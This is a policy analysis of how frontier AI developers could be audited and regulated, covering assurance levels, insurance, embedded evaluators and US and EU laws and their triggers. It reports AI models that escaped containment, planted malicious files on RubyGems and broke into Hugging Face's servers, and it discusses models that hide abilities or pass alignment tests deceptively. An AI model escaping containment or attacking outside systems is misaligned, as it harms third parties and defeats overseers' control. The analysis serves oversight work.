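| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

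At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether the model it is examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen, and the certificate weakens automatically when something important changes. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company may be using great resources to try to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and they suggest it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

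OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests illustrate how the levels differ. An auditor reviewing a released product at AAL-1 would have had no reason to look at them. At AAL-2, the auditor could have found them by sampling internal testing or interviewing the employees who were worried about the tests. At AAL-3, the auditor would probably have known about the tests while they were running. AAL-4 would have added little, because nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the tests from an auditor.

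Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even AAL-2 could cost less than the $4 million to $15 million worth of computing that experts thought OpenAI had used to investigate the break-in. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided someone invested in the necessary tools. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing.

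METR's recent reviews do not fit neatly on this scale. Its eleven-week review at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in time and access, but only for one question. Its OpenAI investigation was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but METR saw far more raw evidence about one incident.

The scale also assumes that there is something definite to audit, which Cotra (2026) doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to pass them. If Cotra is right, auditors can check containment and record-keeping now, but their verdicts on value learning will remain expert opinion. Publishing the evidence would then matter more than certifying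 the conclusion, because other researchers could use the evidence to dispute the conclusion.

### A clearinghouse that assigns and pays auditors

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would no longer let the audited company pay its auditor. One alternative is a clearinghouse, in which developers would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund and an independent body would choose each developer's auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor. Developers could then no longer reward lenient auditors with future work.

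Suppose one of three qualified auditors is lenient. A developer that can choose its auditor will pick the lenient one, but under random assignment it would get that auditor only a third of the time. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a similar arrangement, in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. Congress's final law required the financial regulator to study the idea first, and the regulator never created the board.

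The weakness of this plan is a shortage of qualified auditors. Most people who can judge a training run learned how at a developer. Miles Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both worked at OpenAI. A strict rule against former employees would exclude many of the best candidates, while a loose one would let them review old colleagues' work or companies in which they still own shares. If every qualified auditor has similar ties, random assignment won't remove the conflict of interest. Cooling-off periods would help, but they would shrink the supply of auditors further. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, adds that reviewers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The clearinghouse would therefore have to train auditors and set common methods before its choice of auditor made much difference.

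### Mandatory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure against the harm they cause. The insurer would choose the auditor and set the premium. Because the insurer would have to pay when something goes wrong, it would have less reason than the developer to choose a lenient auditor.

Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion and expects a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. An audit that costs $1 million and reduces this chance to 0.8% saves the insurer an average of $2 million a year in claims. The insurer would pay for the audit and could refuse to cover a developer that kept the auditor out.

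But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above the limit of its cover. The judgment-proof company refused a $100 million precaution that was worth $500 million to the public. That precaution would save this insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurance therefore works best for accidents that are moderately large and happen often enough to price, such as data breaches or damage to a customer's systems. Some insurers have asked regulators whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly and to require explicit AI cover from the advanced developers they buy from.

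### Review by rival companies

Competitors already employ the experts that other reviewers lack, do not depend on the developer for income, and can benefit from exposing its mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of competitor review, in which each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation suggest a variant in which the reviewer is a company in the same industry that has itself been harmed by a developer's failure.

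Testing a rival's released model is much easier than inspecting how it was trained. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from a public report because that evidence could help other developers, so it would be unlikely to show the same evidence to OpenAI. Sharing information could also be dangerous, because the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that teams may take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are. Reviewers from competing companies could also go easy on each other, expecting the same in return, or exaggerate a fault to delay a launch. They might safely review narrow matters, such as whether a sandbox blocks internet access, where a third party can repeat the test and the result reveals little about how the model works. Decisions about alignment training are poorly suited to this kind of review because the training data and graders are among a developer's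 most valuable secrets.

### Government staff

Anthropic has compared METR, which has desks in its offices, to the resident examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks. METR works there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Bank regulators also have powers that METR lacks. If examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to correct it, and in the United States the main regulator of national banks charges the banks compulsory fees.

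A legislature could give government staff the examiners' powers, which no nonprofit or insurer can match. Staff could also act directly on the confidential material they read, so they would not need to publish it. But governments must recruit from the same small group of experts, so an official may be judging a former employer or a company they hope to join. Governments can also have mixed motives, as the Gulf of Mexico's drilling regulator did, and a government that uses the developers' models for defence may be reluctant to stop them.

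Gyges thought Anthropic's offer was so inadequate as a check that it resembled an attempt to evade oversight. The charge applies to every arrangement in which a bad finding has no consequences, because a developer can point to the experts in its building while it carries on as before, and lawmakers may conclude that someone is already in charge. However, METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, disputed its reading of a threshold and found holes in its monitoring, and a company that wanted only a seal of approval would have little reason to allow this. But the charge does not depend on anyone's intentions. If a company may ignore the reviewer, its sincerity gives the public no extra protection when the two disagree about stopping a profitable project.

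Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. No developer has yet given an outside reviewer the power to halt a training run. Anthropic would give up that power if its proposal also let the evaluators' findings halt a run.

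## Laws that take effect at a set condition

Unlike an invited reviewer, a legislature can give an official the power to stop a training run against the developer's wishes. It must also decide when that power, or a duty on the developer, begins. Lawmakers usually tie this to a regulatory trigger, such as the size of a training run or the release of a model. The trigger matters as much as the strictness of the rule, because even a strict rule protects nobody until the trigger occurs.

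### The conditions lawmakers use

| Condition | Example | Too early if | Too late, or never, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁵ operations in the EU | A large model turns out to be harmless | Better methods produce a dangerous model with less computing |
| Company size | $500 million in yearly revenue in California | A rich company trains an ordinary model | A company with few sales trains a dangerous one |
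| Measured capability | A score on a hacking test | The test exaggerates what the model can do in real conditions | The model hides an ability, or the developer tests late |
| Release | A report due before customers get a model | A few trusted partners count as customers | The harm happens in training |
| Internal use | "Extensive" use by the developer's staff | Routine experiments count | The developer decides that its use is not yet extensive |
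| Incident | A report due within 72 hours | Staff report a false alarm | Nobody notices the incident or thinks it serious |
| Date | EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Regulators are not ready | The accident happens first |

Computing power is a popular trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures what goes into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The EU's AI Act partly corrects for this by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, treat a model below the computing threshold as a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such a decision by a simple majority vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

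A capability trigger is tied more directly to the danger, but the developer usually runs the tests, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much then depends on the developer's interpretation.

Some laws take effect only when two conditions are met. California's strictest duties apply only to companies that exceed a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt from those duties, however dangerous its model.

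A law can also apply before regulators can fully enforce it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's full enforcement powers started a year later. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the expert panel's alerts in the meantime. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the full powers started.

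### One training run and two thresholds

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, it passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 9 and California's of 10²⁶ on day 84.

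Both laws can take effect before a model finishes training. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which may be before training begins. The Act then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's law, SB 53, covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. A large company must also have a published safety framework, but its public report on the model is not due until release.

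Suppose a competitor finds a better method and reaches the same ability with a fifth of the computing, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its model is still above the EU's threshold but below California's. If the competitor later adds 8 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which California also counts, the total rises to 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the model crosses California's threshold, perhaps after staff have used it for months.

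A lower threshold catches more of these cases but also covers more ordinary models. Lawmakers can limit the burden on developers of those ordinary models by attaching only light duties, such as notification, to the lower threshold.

### What existing laws leave to developers

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three laws leave most safety-critical design choices with the developer.

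| Law | Who sets the safeguard | Who checks it | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, in its safety framework | The developer; the state receives reports but cannot independently verify them | The developer; the attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE Act | The developer, in its safety framework | The developer; a state office registers companies and receives reports | The developer; the state can seek fines |
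| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, under general duties in the Act | The developer; the Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market; lawyers dispute its power over testing |

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, publish it and follow it. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for the safeguards, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could break. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. Every three months, the company must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments, but it need not include the test data behind them.

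New York's law is nearly identical on these points. It also requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike California's law, New York's does not protect whistleblowers.

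The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own documents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. According to Euronews (2026), most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not. The Code still lets each company define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable.

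In the delegation model, a minimum standard works because someone other than the developer sets it. California and New York instead ask the developer to write its own standard and then hold the developer to it. The EU allows the Commission to challenge a standard that is too low, but the Commission must first learn enough about the AI model to recognize the problem.

### Risks that arise before release

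Companies often place fewer restrictions on the models their own staff use than on the ones they sell. Kwon and Casper describe models that obey any request, can change the company's code and can start training runs. Customers, researchers and journalists soon find faults in a released model, but they can't examine one that only its developer uses.

Release-based laws therefore miss much of the danger. In California and New York, a company does not have to publish its report on a model until it offers the model to someone else. Both states' laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A company could give a model a few more tasks and permissions every week without ever deciding that extensive use had begun.

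In the EU, a company must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes. They can ask for more only if they know the model exists.

Fixed reporting dates create another gap. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. At OpenAI in 2026, only about two weeks separated the alarm of 27 June from the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

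Kwon and Casper analysed the wording of these laws before most had any enforcement record, so they identified possible gaps rather than observed failures. The July break-in supports their concern, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. But they also recognise that developers constantly use models to improve them, and that a law triggered by every such use would burden harmless research. A narrower trigger could cover specific permissions, such as internet access or the ability to start a training run, which an inspector can check more easily than "extensive" use.

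### The EU's first enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation followed on 10 August on how the Commission gains access to models, appoints outside experts and conducts cases that may end in fines. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that a developer can now face a fine simply for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

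The Commission began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered protection against security threats, outside testing, monitoring after release and summaries of training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received closer attention. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

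In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

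An earlier incident shows how much the system depends on what companies choose to report. In May 2026, OpenAI's models infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its models had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

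The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) described such a report as a legal requirement, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the EU AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

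### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that this exempts the summer's incidents, because letting a model escape does not put it into service. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

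The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. An unnamed Commission official was more cautious, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

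The official's version would make the EU's containment rule an incident trigger, so the Commission could act only after containment had failed. A developer could run an unsafe test without consequence as long as nothing escaped. The threat of a fine would still give developers a reason to be careful, but nobody outside the company could demand a stronger sandbox beforehand.

Kwon and Casper read the research exemption narrowly. They point out that the Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use", and that its preamble counts a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On this reading, a company that uses a model for everyday work can't call it research. However, the same passage of the preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, which gives developers a counterargument.

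The Act also denies the exemption to tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as planned trials that gather data outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, so this exclusion may not apply even though the models attacked a real company. Scannell's reading is therefore plausible for a model that never leaves the research stage. It would protect OpenAI less clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, which The Next Web called OpenAI's flagship.

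Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the difficulty comes from the Act's origins in product law, which is built around putting goods on the market. Courts may have to settle the question. Until they do, a developer cannot be sure whether EU law covers its training runs, and any fine the Commission imposes could be overturned on appeal.

### What two US bills would add

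No U.S. federal law specifically authorizes an official to stop a dangerous training run. Two bills show different ways to provide outside control.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request, and could not release an advanced system unless they complied. This would give the government much better evidence than California receives. But the bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so the ban on release would not apply to a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper also point out that officials can only request material from companies they know about.

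Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and divides their developers into three groups.

| Developer | Condition, over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None beyond the computing threshold | Report on each new model at release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
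| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

These verifiers are independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the Department of Commerce would license. An IVO would cover internal use as well as released models, see unredacted records, and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. This standard comes from outside the company,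 but it is loose because the bill does not say how to weigh a commercial benefit against a small chance of mass death.

An IVO's recommendations would also have limited force. A developer would have to tell the IVO how it intended to carry them out, then include the IVO's opinion of that answer in a report to the government. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding access or reports, but no specific fine for refusing a recommendation. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The developer would choose its own IVO, which could weaken the IVO's independence. The department could revoke the licence of an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards, but the bill would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

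Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

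On 5 July 2026 OpenAI's staff found that models had compromised an internal service. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, so a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the models began running programs on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack. Its law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

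But OpenAI regarded the July discovery mainly as a security fault and might not have thought it had anything to report. Even with a report, an official would have had to understand it and find a risk of far greater harm than the break-in caused, all within three days. Such a power would be more useful against a danger that builds over weeks.

The bill's computing threshold has a different flaw, which is that the Department of Commerce could raise it but never lower it. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and the department would need a new law to cover them.

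The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Its sponsors aim this provision at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but if the department enforced them weakly, no state could make up for it.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step in September. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even a quick reintroduction would take time to have an effect, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a further year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed.

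### Rigid rules, weak regulators and capture

Supporters of IVOs worry that detailed rules would soon be out of date. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", said Andrew Freedman of Fathom. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. However, developers would choose among them, and New York's emissions-testing garages became more lenient when drivers had more garages to choose from.

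The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) pointed out that researchers still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, which is a problem for both approaches. A licence can't supply a reliable test for hidden misalignment if nobody has invented one. The case against specific rules is weaker for containment, where reliable checks already exist. A rule against giving models live internet access during training would be easy to state and to check. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators consider restricting internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

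Other critics doubt that governments have enough staff to oversee AI developers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The American aviation regulator had 45 people overseeing Boeing, while the AI Office has dozens of companies to watch. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office already had the legal powers but needed more resources, expertise and political support.

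The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office access to more experts, but they come from a small community. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR. Regulators who depend on such people may come to see risks as the developers do, which is a form of regulatory capture that doesn't require bribery.

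Governments also face outside pressure. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. If the Commission expects fines to lead to tariffs, it has a reason to be lenient. In the United States, some resistance to overriding state laws comes from defenders of state power. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the idea a "non-starter" when an earlier draft of a federal bill appeared.

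### What a company's support for regulation means

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea. OpenAI has said that it worked closely with the Commission on carrying out the AI Act.

The leaders may be sincere, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict. If competition is the main obstacle to caution, their support is a reason to legislate.

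Companies could make the same statements out of self-interest. A company that has just suffered an embarrassing failure may hope to look responsible, or to shape a law it expects anyway. It may want one federal law to replace stricter state laws. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors, although this explains little of the support for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which places its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

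How developers act under existing rules is better evidence than their general statements, but that evidence is mixed. According to IAPP, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in spring 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos and had declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons to limit access to a model with strong hacking abilities. Despite offering access, OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems.

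The laws specify who must do what and who may intervene, but the record is too short to show whether officials will use their powers or whether developers will change their designs. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to enforce its rules for four months and had not announced a fine under them against any AI developer. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Even a longer record would be hard to interpret, because most of these laws apply to the same few companies, leaving no similar group of unregulated developers for comparison.

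A company would give a stronger sign of sincerity by supporting a specific clause that would have stopped one of its own projects. OpenAI, for example, could endorse a rule letting an outside official suspend hacking tests like those it restarted on 7 July.
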